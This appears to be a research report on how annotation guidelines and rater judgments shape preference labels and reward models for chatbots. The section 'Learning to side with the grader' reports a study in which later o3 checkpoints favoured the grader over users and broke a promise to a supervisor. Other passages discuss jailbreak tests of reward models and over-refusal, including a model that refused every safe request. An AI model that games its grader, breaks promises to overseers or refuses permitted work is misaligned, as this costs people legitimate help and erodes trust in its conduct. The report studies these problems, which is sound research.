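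Candidate responses can differ between datasets even when raters get the same instruction. PRISM and Community Alignment both told raters to start conversations about values. Paired responses in PRISM often differed in whether the chatbot would discuss a subject such as abortion at all, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content, such as whether they offered concrete steps or advice about mindset. This is probably because the two projects generated responses differently.

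Raters can disagree even when they judge the same prompts and responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with experts on MultiPref, where two people from each group judged every pair of responses. The groups picked opposite winners on 29.8 percent of items, although both ranked six models in the same order. Some of those reversals must be noise, since two crowdworkers would also sometimes disagree with two others.

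*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* found that raters in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF prioritized principles differently. The guidelines may not explain this, because although they differed greatly, so did nearly everything else about the two datasets. Movva and colleagues also note that their features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them. A reward model can learn such correlations whether or not they are causal.

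Differences among raters within one dataset are better evidence of taste, because they all worked under the same instructions. Community Alignment's raters generally disliked answers in paragraphs and preferred bulleted lists, but the researchers estimate that 18 percent had the opposite preference. No other feature divided raters as much. This evidence is still imperfect, because raters wrote some of their own prompts.

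A developer may have to correct a pattern in the labels without knowing its cause. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on Arena's votes got only 8.9 percent of a safety test right, where guessing would score 25 percent. They reversed up to 1,000 votes in which people had preferred unsafe content to a refusal, and the score rose to 46.2 percent with no loss elsewhere. But anyone who analyzes the altered data without knowing about the change will overestimate how much visitors liked refusals.

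### Changing only the guideline

To isolate an instruction's effect, researchers would have to change only the guideline, collect labels from comparable raters and train a reward model on each set of labels. Researchers do not appear to have published such an experiment with human raters and chatbot responses in 2025 or 2026.

The closest substitute uses an AI rater. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model judge responses to the same prompts under six sets of instructions, then trained a chatbot directly on each set of labels. Adding a general guideline to a bare request for a comparison changed the average benchmark score from 41.5 to 41.3, too small a difference to mean much. Replacing a general guideline with a detailed one for each type of task lowered the score from 41.2 to 40.3. The researchers suspect the detailed checklists narrowed the AI's judgment. But benchmark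 scores can't show which preferences changed, and people may respond to checklists differently than an AI does.

Other recent projects change too much at once or lack a comparison:

- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) credits clear annotation protocols with much better reward models, but its data were also better structured and verified.
- *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports that unanimous agreement on whether answers were correct rose from 61 to 75 percent after the team refined its instructions in pilot rounds. It didn't train a reward model on each version.
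- *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) deliberately gave its 16 raters no fixed weights for different qualities, so that their choices would show how people trade them off. There was no second group with fixed weights.

Two older experiments come close to the right design, though neither used preference data. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned raters to groups and trained a model on each group's labels, but they varied the annotation form rather than the rules. Balagopalan and colleagues varied whether people judged features or violations of a rule. In an extra condition, people judged features knowing what the judgments were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office. Their judgments still differed from those of people judging violations, so missing context can't explain the gap.

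A good test case would be OpenAI's suspicion that InstructGPT hedged about the pumpkin because raters were instructed to reward epistemic humility. Researchers could randomly assign raters to the original guideline or a copy without that instruction, then have both groups label the same response pairs, many with one direct and one hedged answer to an easy question. They would keep every label, without review or filtering, and train several reward models on each group's data, because results vary between training runs. Kern and colleagues trained ten per condition.

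The labels themselves wouldn't cost much. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d in how often raters choose the hedged answer, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 3.9 / d²

labels. A difference of 5 points requires roughly 1,570 per group, or about 130 hours of work at five minutes each. The real number would be higher, because labels from the same rater aren't independent. Training good reward models may also take more data, although reversing 1,000 votes was enough to change one substantially.

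To test the effect of a guideline change, using separate groups of raters is safer than asking the same raters twice. If 40 percent of labels changed after the guideline did, most of that could be ordinary inconsistency, since the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed about a third of their choices under the same guideline.

Movva's method could then search for side effects on features that nobody thought to test. Because the raters would be randomly assigned and both groups would see the same prompts and responses, any difference beyond chance would come from the guideline. If only the reward models trained under the original guideline scored hedged answers higher, OpenAI's explanation would be right. If both sets did, the raters probably liked hedging anyway, and deleting the instruction wouldn't have prevented the hedging in the pumpkin answer.

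## What a reward model can and cannot recover from the labels

A developer with labels from only one version of a guideline has to infer from them what the raters thought. The guideline acts as a function that maps the raters' private judgments of two responses to labels. If two different sets of judgments lead to the same labels, nobody can tell from the labels which set the raters held, and collecting more labels under the same guideline doesn't help. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it, and much of what a company might want to learn from preference data is not identifiable.

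### A majority that leaves no trace

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets. One response explains the risk and suggests an alternative, and the other declines and tells him to see a doctor. Of 100 raters, 70 privately prefer the direct answer, so without a rule, a reward model trained on their labels would score it about 0.85 higher than the refusal (the natural logarithm of 70/30). But the guideline forbids specific medical advice, so all 100 raters choose the refusal. Their labels would be the same if none of them had preferred the direct answer.

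Real raters sometimes ignore a rule, which gives the developer a little to work with. If a share p of raters prefer the direct answer, and each of them follows the rule anyway with probability c, then

observed share for the direct answer = p × (1 − c)

Suppose the direct answer wins 7 percent of the comparisons. This could happen if 70 percent of raters prefer it but nine in ten of those follow the rule and choose the other answer. It could also happen if 14 percent prefer it and half of them follow the rule, or if 7 percent prefer it and all of them ignore the rule. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs separate evidence about how often raters comply.

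### Credit for the wrong feature

A rule can also lead a reward model to reward something that isn't in the rule. Suppose that in every pair the medical rule decides, the losing response gives forbidden advice, while the winning response avoids it and also hedges. The winner gets 95 percent of the labels. A simple reward model adds a points for hedging and subtracts b points for a violation, so the gap between the two responses is a + b. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 95 percent win rate means that

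a + b = ln(95/5) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

The labels determine this sum but neither of its parts. This matters when a user asks something the rule doesn't cover, such as how long to boil an egg, because only the term a distinguishes a hedged answer from a direct one.

| Points for hedging (a) | Penalty for a violation (b) | Predicted wins for a hedged answer where no rule applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.94 | 50% |
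| 1.47 | 1.47 | 81% |
| 2.94 | 0 | 95% |

All three versions fit the training labels equally well, so which one the reward model learns depends on the training method. Many methods penalize large weights, and in this simple model a penalty on a² + b² would make a and b equal. The chatbot would then learn to hedge about eggs even if no rater liked hedging and no instruction asked for it. OpenAI also saw hedging in InstructGPT but suspected a different cause, the instruction about epistemic humility. A million more labels of the same kind wouldn't help, but a hundred labels on pairs in which both responses obey the rule and only one hedges would be enough to tell 50, 81 and 95 percent apart.

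Style and rule-following occur together in real data. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding such shortcuts, examined RewardBench 2, a public test set for reward models. In its safety section, apologetic refusal wording raised the odds that a response was preferred by a factor of 161, and the wording always pointed to the preferred response. A reward model could therefore do well on many of these items by rewarding apologies, without recognizing a dangerous request. The analysis covers only the test data, so it doesn't show that any particular reward model does this.

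Developers already try to correct for length and formatting. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that the problem is broader, because a model can learn the wrong cause of raters' preferences whenever two underlying features rarely occur apart. It recommends that developers deliberately vary such features when they collect data, since changing the model's design can only partly solve the problem.

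What raters notice adds another unknown. In Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of one response's wins over the other's) follow

log-odds = default + attention × true difference

The true difference is what a rater would conclude after considering everything relevant. The default covers habits such as favoring a confident tone or the response on the left. Suppose the two deposit letters split the raters evenly, so the log-odds are 0. The letters may be equally good. The wrong deadline may also make Response B 3 points worse, but nobody checks the date, so attention is 0. Or raters may half notice the error, and B's confident tone offsets it: 1.5 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0. Xing calls a comparison like the first "hard because close" and one with an unnoticed error "hard because hidden". Xing proves that for any true scores and any levels of attention,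 some set of defaults fits the labels exactly. Neither a larger reward model nor more labels can therefore show which explanation is right.

### A minority that cares more

Labels also contain little information about how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. For poorer users, that information could determine whether they can afford college.

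Suppose 60 percent of users prefer Response A, which leaves out the grant, by 1 unit, and 40 percent prefer Response B, which includes it, by 5 units. If everyone votes for the response they prefer, A wins 60 percent of the votes and gets a reward 0.41 higher than B's. But averaged over all users, B is better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units.

Some of this difference would show if people chose less consistently. If they followed the Bradley–Terry model, A's lukewarm supporters would pick B about 27 percent of the time, while B's supporters would almost never pick A. A's share would fall to 44 percent, and the reward model would favor B. But the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly flat for strong preferences. If the minority preferred B by 50 units instead of 5, B's average advantage would grow from 1.4 to 19.4 units, but A's share would only fall from 44.1 to 43.9 percent. *AI Alignment From Social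 Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result. Unless the curve is a straight line, two populations can produce identical win rates but differ in which response is better on average, even with only two responses.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this can get. They let each person's utility run from 0 to 1 and assume that people choose by the Bradley–Terry model, where a number β sets how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 5, someone whose utility is 1 for one response and 0 for the other picks the first 99 percent of the time. Even then, if each person makes only one comparison, their formula implies that no training method can guarantee more than about 40 percent of the best achievable average utility. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee, and its losses can grow exponentially with β when training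 also limits how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. Nash learning, which trains a chatbot to win comparisons without reducing preferences to a single score, reaches the best possible guarantee. These results are for constructed worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

Differences between prompts raise the same difficulty for a developer that cares only about its own goals. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt with a model that improves the wording on two others. The second model wins two comparisons out of three. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only "which is better" labels can always find the model a developer most prefers.

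They also had five people state how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. On held-out pairs, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with a squared error 56 percent smaller than that of a model trained on ordinary labels. This evidence is limited because the test measured the same quantity that the first model had trained on, and nobody actually paid. Dividing each person's amounts by their usual spread, as Whitfill and Slocum recommend, also hides the difference between someone who cares deeply about every answer and someone who barely cares. Still, the method added only 6 to 10 percent to the labeling time.

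It is debatable whether a chatbot should follow the strongest feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and raters who knew about the weighting could exaggerate. But a company with only the votes can't deliberately choose whether to give that extra weight.

### Guidelines as hidden context

Labels from different people, or from different versions of a guideline, usually end up in one dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. It includes who the rater was and which criterion she applied. It also includes how she read the instructions, which even the company may not know.

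Suppose a company pools equal numbers of deposit labels made with and without the rule against factual errors. Raters prefer B in 73 percent of the labels made without the rule and 5 percent of those made with it, so B's share of the pool is 39 percent. A reward model trained on the pool would score A about 0.45 higher than B, a gap that reflects neither the raters' opinion nor the company's rule.

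Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on pooled labels ranks three or more responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its chance of beating another response, averaged over all the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, that every pair is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give any response any score. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

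An example from Xing shows how strange the result can be. Response A is truly better than B, and B is truly better than C, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see. With moderate values, raters choose as follows:

| Comparison | Winner | Winner's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | A | 60% |
| A and C | A | 60% |
| B and C | B | 88% |

The majority picks the better response in every comparison. But A wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average, while B wins 40 percent against A and 88 percent against C, which averages to 64 percent, so the reward model ranks B first. Without C, it would have ranked A first.

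Adding a near-copy of B also gives A the higher score again. Raters split evenly between B and its copy, which lowers B's average to about 59 percent and leaves A's at 60. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that standard reward learning is sensitive to such near-copies, and note that chatbots naturally produce them. So the way a company samples candidate responses can change which of two responses scores higher, even when raters' opinion of the two stays the same.

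Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, training still ranks responses by average utility. Guidelines rarely affect every response in the same way. A rule against medical advice, for example, affects only the responses that give such advice.

A guideline can even produce labels that no set of scores fits. OpenAI's evaluation rule for InstructGPT was to prefer the more truthful response unless the other was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful. Suppose there are three responses, each one step more helpful and one step less truthful than the one before. Suppose also that two steps, but not one, count as "much more helpful", and that two steps still count as "slightly less truthful". Raters who apply the rule perfectly will choose the first response over the second, the second over the third, and the third over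 the first. Each response wins once and loses once, so training gives all three the same score. An engineer would take the equal scores to mean that the raters were indifferent, although they agreed on every pair.

Cycles can arise without a guideline. Xing found more of them in Chatbot Arena's votes than chance would explain, and Halpern and colleagues note that pooling the preferences of people who are each consistent can also create them. Practical reward models add another problem because they can't give every response its own independent score. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one response below another even when every rater preferred the lower-ranked one.

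### Detecting that something is missing

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced the kind of distributional reward model that *Diverging Preferences* later tested on split labels. One version predicts an average and a variance for each response's score. Another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. From either version they calculate

r² = variation in average scores between responses / total variation

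A low r² suggests that much of the variation comes from something the reward model can't see.

The method was tested on Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness labels. With the average-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The lower value for the combined labels revealed the mixture, even though the method had no information about which question each worker had answered.

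The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. For each jailbreak, they had a safe response and a harmful one, and they counted how often a reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with workers about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The "cautious" models in the table rate each response using a score near the bottom of the range they predict for it.

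| Labels used for training | Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Average and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Average and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Fixed set of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
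| Both | Fixed set of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The new models did worse than the standard one until the researchers made their scoring cautious. The best of them then failed about half as often as the standard model, but its agreement on helpfulness was 2 points lower. The experiment tested only the reward models' scores, not chatbots trained on them.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons alone can't determine the averages and variances in such a model. Adding the same constant to every average leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as does doubling all the averages and standard deviations together. Neither change affects r² or the order of the cautious scores, so the earlier results suffer less than one might expect. But the model's scores can only be used to compare responses, not to tell whether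 a response is good enough. Fang and colleagues show that two coarse labels per response, one for passing a low bar and one for passing a high bar, are enough to determine both the averages and the variances.

Neither method helps with the ibuprofen question. If all 100 raters follow the rule, their labels show no disagreement for a model to detect. A strictly enforced guideline can therefore make a dataset look unusually free of hidden context. These methods work best when raters follow a guideline inconsistently or the company changes it halfway through labeling.

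### Responses nobody compared

Suppose raters compare refusals with other refusals, and petition plans with other plans, but never a refusal with a plan. They prefer the polite refusal to the curt one by 1 point and the detailed plan to the vague one by 2. These scores fit the labels perfectly for any value of k:

| Response | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Curt refusal | 0 |
| Polite refusal | 1 |
| Vague plan | k |
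| Detailed plan | k + 2 |

The chatbot learns to refuse if k is −10 and to help if k is 10. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training recovers preferences only for the pairs that appear in the data.

A single pair that connects the two groups would determine k. But when a pair sets a plan against a refusal, a content policy typically decides it. If raters must always choose the refusal, that rule sets the score of every plan relative to every refusal, however carefully the raters compared the plans with each other.

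Comparisons can also connect responses only weakly. Pukdee and colleagues define a connectivity measure for how tightly the comparisons in a dataset constrain the scores that matter in later use. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
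| --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| SHP (from Reddit) | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that emphasize safety had the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy. But accuracy didn't depend on connectivity alone. HH-RLHF did slightly worse than PKU-SafeRLHF despite its higher connectivity, and UltraFeedback did better than SHP, which the researchers attribute to larger score differences between responses. The test labels came from another reward model, so accuracy here measures agreement with that model.

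A company can weaken the connections without removing any subject. Some developers sample many responses and keep only the best and the worst for comparison. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), as the sample grows, the comparisons concentrate on a few pairs and the data reveal less about the responses in between. Deliberately varied candidates, like those in Community Alignment, should help.

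A real reward model still gives every response some score, because it starts as a language model and generalizes from what it learned earlier. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that this starting point affects the scores. They had reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data, and "Freedom" scored highest with the Llama version and "Love" with the Gemma version.

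Christian and colleagues then trained their own small reward models with identical data and settings. The gap was widest early in training and narrowed with more labels. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. Preference data presumably contain few comparisons that bear on freedom and love, so the labels do little to determine those scores. One-word answers are an artificial test, but the same thing probably happens with k. When a company deletes a whole kind of comparison, the language model it started from determines how the reward model scores those cases.

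### What still leaks through

Existing labels can contain traces of the judgments a guideline suppressed, for example when raters break the rule. Suppose raters choose the forbidden direct answer in 2 percent of pairs about rare diseases and 12 percent of pairs about common painkillers. The rate of rule-breaking is p × (1 − c), where p is the share of raters who privately want a direct answer and c is the share of those raters who comply. If c is the same for both topics, p is six times as large for painkillers. The developer learns this ratio without knowing either value of p. The estimate depends on equal compliance, but raters may break a rule more readily when they feel strongly. Quality checks also tend to delete these labels, as Meta's filter for Llama 2 did.

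Prompts the rule doesn't cover provide other clues. A rater who nearly always picks the direct answer about car repairs may want directness about medicine too, or she may want more careful answers there, and her labels on car repairs can't show which. Prompts just outside the rule, such as questions about vitamins or sleep, are probably a better guide than distant ones.

Written reasons can reveal an override more explicitly, as when a rater writes that she chose the refusal only because of the medical rule. Raters probably make such remarks less often when they are given a set formula, like Nvidia's, or know their reasons may be reviewed.

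The time a rater takes to choose a label may also help recover her preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite research in which response times carried information about the strength of a preference. A rater who responds slowly under a strict rule could disagree with the rule, or she could be reading carefully.

### Learning to side with the grader

The rewards used to train a chatbot can also leave its goal undetermined. They come from a grader, an automated process that scores the chatbot's output. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to help users behaves the same way as one that tries to satisfy the grader, so the rewards favor neither. The two models behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what users want.

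Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write code. If each tends to use the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader.

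Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They set the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against fictional EU laws, and measured the results on 14 coding evaluations. On average, later versions sided with the grader more. The balance between the other parties changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at learning from the documents.

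A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty, and 9 percent of the time when the documents swapped the two preferences. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

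These results apply to guidelines only indirectly, because the grader in the documents was an automatic code checker and nobody in the experiment labeled responses or followed a rulebook. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they expect the tendency to be strongest where training pressure is strongest, as in coding.

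But their definition of a grader includes reward models, and a guideline that overrides raters' judgments creates the kind of conflict they studied. On the ibuprofen question, most raters privately want the direct answer, but the reward model scores the refusal higher. A chatbot that learned to track what its reward model scores highly would do better in training than one that tracked what people want, and the gap would grow with every rule that departs from raters' judgments. Researchers could test for this with the same method, using invented documents about a rating guideline and invented ordinary conversations. So far, a chatbot's refusal to discuss ibuprofen isn't evidence of this tendency, because the chatbot may have learned only a narrow habit of refusing medical questions.

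## Ways to record or restore the missing judgments

A company can learn what raters think about the ibuprofen question by asking some of them to judge it without the medical rule. It would show a random sample of the pairs that the rule decides to a separate group of raters and ask which response they would rather a chatbot gave. It would also promise not to review these answers, because raters who expect a review start to predict what the reviewer would choose.

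If 300 raters each give their own opinion on one pair, the company can estimate to within about 5 percentage points the share who prefer the direct answer. If 70 percent prefer it but it wins only 7 percent of comparisons under the rule, nine in ten of the raters who prefer it are choosing the refusal because of the rule. At five minutes each, 300 opinions take 25 hours. The company can keep training on the rule-based labels and use the opinions only to decide whether to keep the rule.

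Asking the same raters both questions would show which of them overrode their own view, but the first answer could influence the second. A quicker option is to put a checkbox marked "I chose this only because of the guideline" beside the ordinary label. Raters who worry about how they are evaluated may leave it empty, so the company should expect an undercount.

### Adding answers to the form

If many raters press a "neither is good enough" button, engineers know they need better candidate responses, for example from negatively correlated sampling, before they pay for more comparisons. Pairs that raters mark "cannot judge" should go to someone who knows the subject. These buttons don't help when the guideline already determines the answer.

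Written reasons can show whether a rater forgave the wrong deadline in the deposit letter or never saw it. They work best when raters use their own words and explain only a sample of pairs, because people who must justify every choice will soon reuse the same sentence.

Coyne goes further and recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. Even "helpfulness" mixes correctness, coherence, complexity and length. In Coyne's scheme, the company may decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because outsiders have little standing in the matter. Raters supply evidence on whether a medication dose is correct. A representative sample of the public decides whether the chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The election result is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks a refusal to state it also raises an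 issue of democratic legitimacy.

For the deposit letters, someone with legal training would check the deadline, and people who have dealt with landlords would judge whether the letter is likely to work. The company or the public would decide whether a chatbot should write legal letters at all. The scheme needs more computing power, and it doesn't specify how to combine the answers when they conflict. Coyne replies that any single reward score already depends on some weighting of these answers, usually an unstated one. A company could make the weighting less arbitrary by also asking some raters to make one overall choice on the same pairs, without a rule to follow.

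### Letting a jury disagree

Jury learning keeps each rater's labels separate until the final decision. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Jury Learning* on a dataset in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Five people rated each comment, so the average person rated about 31. When they reduced the scale to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters disagreed with one another 35.9 percent of the time.

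The method has four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each rater would score a comment she has never seen. It uses the text, her past ratings and the groups she belongs to, much as a film service predicts what a customer will like.
2. A developer describes a jury, usually of twelve, for instance six women and six men, split evenly between four racial groups.
3. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's score and averages the scores within each jury.
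4. The median of those averages becomes the verdict, so a few badly predicted jurors have little influence.

Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed their own juries. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found among the raters who implicitly decide under the usual method. The new juries changed the verdict on 14 percent of comments. Predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

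The 14 percent figure is good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but it can't show that the new verdicts are better, because these disputes have no independent right answer. With an average error of 0.62 on a scale of 0 to 4, the system will also misjudge individual jurors fairly often. Gordon and colleagues note that the median gives less protection when the model is wrong about most jurors in the same way.

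Other methods, including distributional preference learning, predict how widely judgments vary. A developer might learn from them that 40 percent of people would call a comment toxic, but not who those people are. Jury learning provides that information, which matters if, say, most of the 40 percent belong to the group that the comment attacks.

It restores votes that a majority would otherwise discard, but it can't restore views that raters never recorded. If the worker who found "kick the latinos out" hateful gave the answer he expected the client to want, a model trained on his labels would simulate a juror who doesn't mind such comments. Likewise, in the ibuprofen case, every simulated juror would vote for the refusal.

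Coyne treats jury learning as a way to give raters authority, but the developer still picks the jury. Gordon and colleagues' software can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. An auditor could use this to check how easily a verdict changes, but a company could also use it to pick a jury that gives the verdict it wants. A company that published the jury's composition before seeing any verdicts could not do this.

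Preference data for chatbots often have only one label per comparison, which doesn't by itself rule out jury learning, because the model learns from each person's labels across many items. A pool of 40 contractors like InstructGPT's is a bigger obstacle, because many jury seats would have only one or two people to fill them.

### Taking the rules out of the labels

Raters' own opinions can also be a poor guide. In an OpenAI experiment comparing responses to users who mentioned self-harm, some raters favored responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, blame instructions that were too vague. Fixing such a problem usually means rewriting the guideline and collecting new labels.

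Their alternative leaves people to judge helpfulness and gives the safety rules to a language model. Researchers break a policy into short statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A grader, which is another language model, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The chatbot's reward during training is then

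total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × P(statement 1) + w₂ × P(statement 2) + …

Engineers don't choose the weights w by hand. They have a model write an ideal response, some flawed ones and a forbidden one for each prompt, then adjust the weights to reduce

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

The loss reaches zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop.

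Suppose the helpfulness score is 2.0 for the direct answer about ibuprofen and 0.5 for the refusal (all numbers are invented). The statement "gives specific medical advice" has a weight of −4, and the grader gives it a probability of 0.95 for the direct answer and 0.05 for the refusal. Multiplying the weight by each probability and adding the result to the helpfulness score gives −1.8 for the direct answer and 0.3 for the refusal, so the refusal wins. The company can drop the rule by setting the weight to zero, which puts the direct answer ahead by 1.5. The company then has to repeat the last stage of training but needs no new labels. If raters had applied the rule themselves, their labels would contain the penalty and nobody could subtract it.

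Mu and colleagues compared three models, each about the size of GPT-4. All three learned from helpfulness labels. One also learned from human safety labels, and another also learned from rule-based rewards. Researchers who knew the policy well judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | Responses without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
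| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Plus human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score treats a harmful response and a needless refusal as equally bad, which is why the model with no safety labels beats the one with human safety labels. A company that worries more about harm might prefer the human-label model. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection, it avoided forbidden content 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.0 percent for the rule-based model.

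The human labels also had a flaw that better planning could have avoided. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the test. Only about a third of the safe requests had a refusal among the responses raters saw, so the data had too few examples of raters preferring another response to a refusal. The team fixed this by inserting refusals from a list of about 50, and the table shows the corrected version. Some of the gap between 91.7 and 97.1 may therefore reflect which responses raters compared rather than a limit of human judgment.

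Rule-based rewards can also partly correct for old labels. When the team added them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, safety improved and needless refusals fell by 10 percent. The old rule was still in the reward model, but the new reward outweighed it.

None of this can show that a rule is wrong. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy, and their evaluators checked responses against that policy. If the policy wrongly forbids advice about ibuprofen, a chatbot that always refuses to give it gets a perfect score. The helpfulness labels can't reveal the mistake either, because they contain no requests for unsafe content. On requests that called for a refusal, the helpfulness model scored a good refusal, a judgmental refusal and the forbidden answer similarly. Moving the rule out of the labels keeps it from distorting them, but the company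 still has to ask people about the cases the rule covers to find out whether it is wrong.

The method suits rules that a grader can check easily. Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to use for judging whether an essay is good, and suggest using human labels for such judgments.

### Rubrics, constitutions and AI graders

A rubric applies the same idea to a single prompt. For the deposit question, it might award points for a usable letter, a correct deadline and a mention of small claims court. A rubric can therefore reward something that none of the candidate responses contains, depending on who writes it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, the 2026 project that gave its raters no fixed weights, derives rubrics from people's choices, which still limit what the rubrics can contain.

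A constitution is a broader list of principles that a language model uses to compare responses. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, the model in Anthropic's original method draws one principle for each comparison and never weighs the whole list, so chance can decide which of two conflicting principles applies. Coyne sees judgment coming both from the designers, who express their own views by choosing the principles, and from the model, which fills in the principles' meaning using the text it was trained on. In "collective" versions, members of the public choose the principles.

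Companies now publish long documents of this kind. According to *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI's Model Spec contains both firm limits, such as avoiding extremist content, and subjective traits like "rational optimism". A grader can check the limits fairly mechanically but has to use judgment for the traits. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used more than 300,000 generated requests that set principles against each other, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in published specifications. In those cases an AI grader makes the choice a rater would otherwise make, and its verdict is not evidence of what people want. But the list of cases is useful because it identifies the questions most worth asking people.

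More detailed instructions don't necessarily make an AI rater better. In an experiment on AI raters, He et al. found that detailed guidelines made results slightly worse. Their best result came from the simplest method, in which a Llama model scored one response at a time from 0 to 9, without a guideline or a second response for comparison. A chatbot trained on those scores averaged 43.5 on five benchmarks, up from 34.0 before training. The average was 40.3 with pairwise comparisons and a detailed guideline for each task.

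That result is weak evidence about what people prefer, because AI judges score three of the five benchmarks, and those three account for about 80 percent of the gap between 43.5 and 40.3. A grader without a guideline may favor the same responses as other AI judges. The experiment is still a reason to test short instructions for AI graders.

### Measuring the room that principles leave

An auditor can estimate how many comparisons a set of principles would actually settle. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* does this for the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and for PKU-SafeRLHF, with 21 principles such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". GPT-4o judged which response in each pair fitted each principle better, or that neither did. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

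- *Consensus*: at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other. If someone needs an ambulance, "911" beats "You should call the emergency telephone number".
- *Conflict*: at least one principle favors each response. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" defers to experts.
- *Indifference*: no principle favors either response.

Between 15 and 20 percent of pairs were conflicts. The paper then looks at how often raters went against a consensus:

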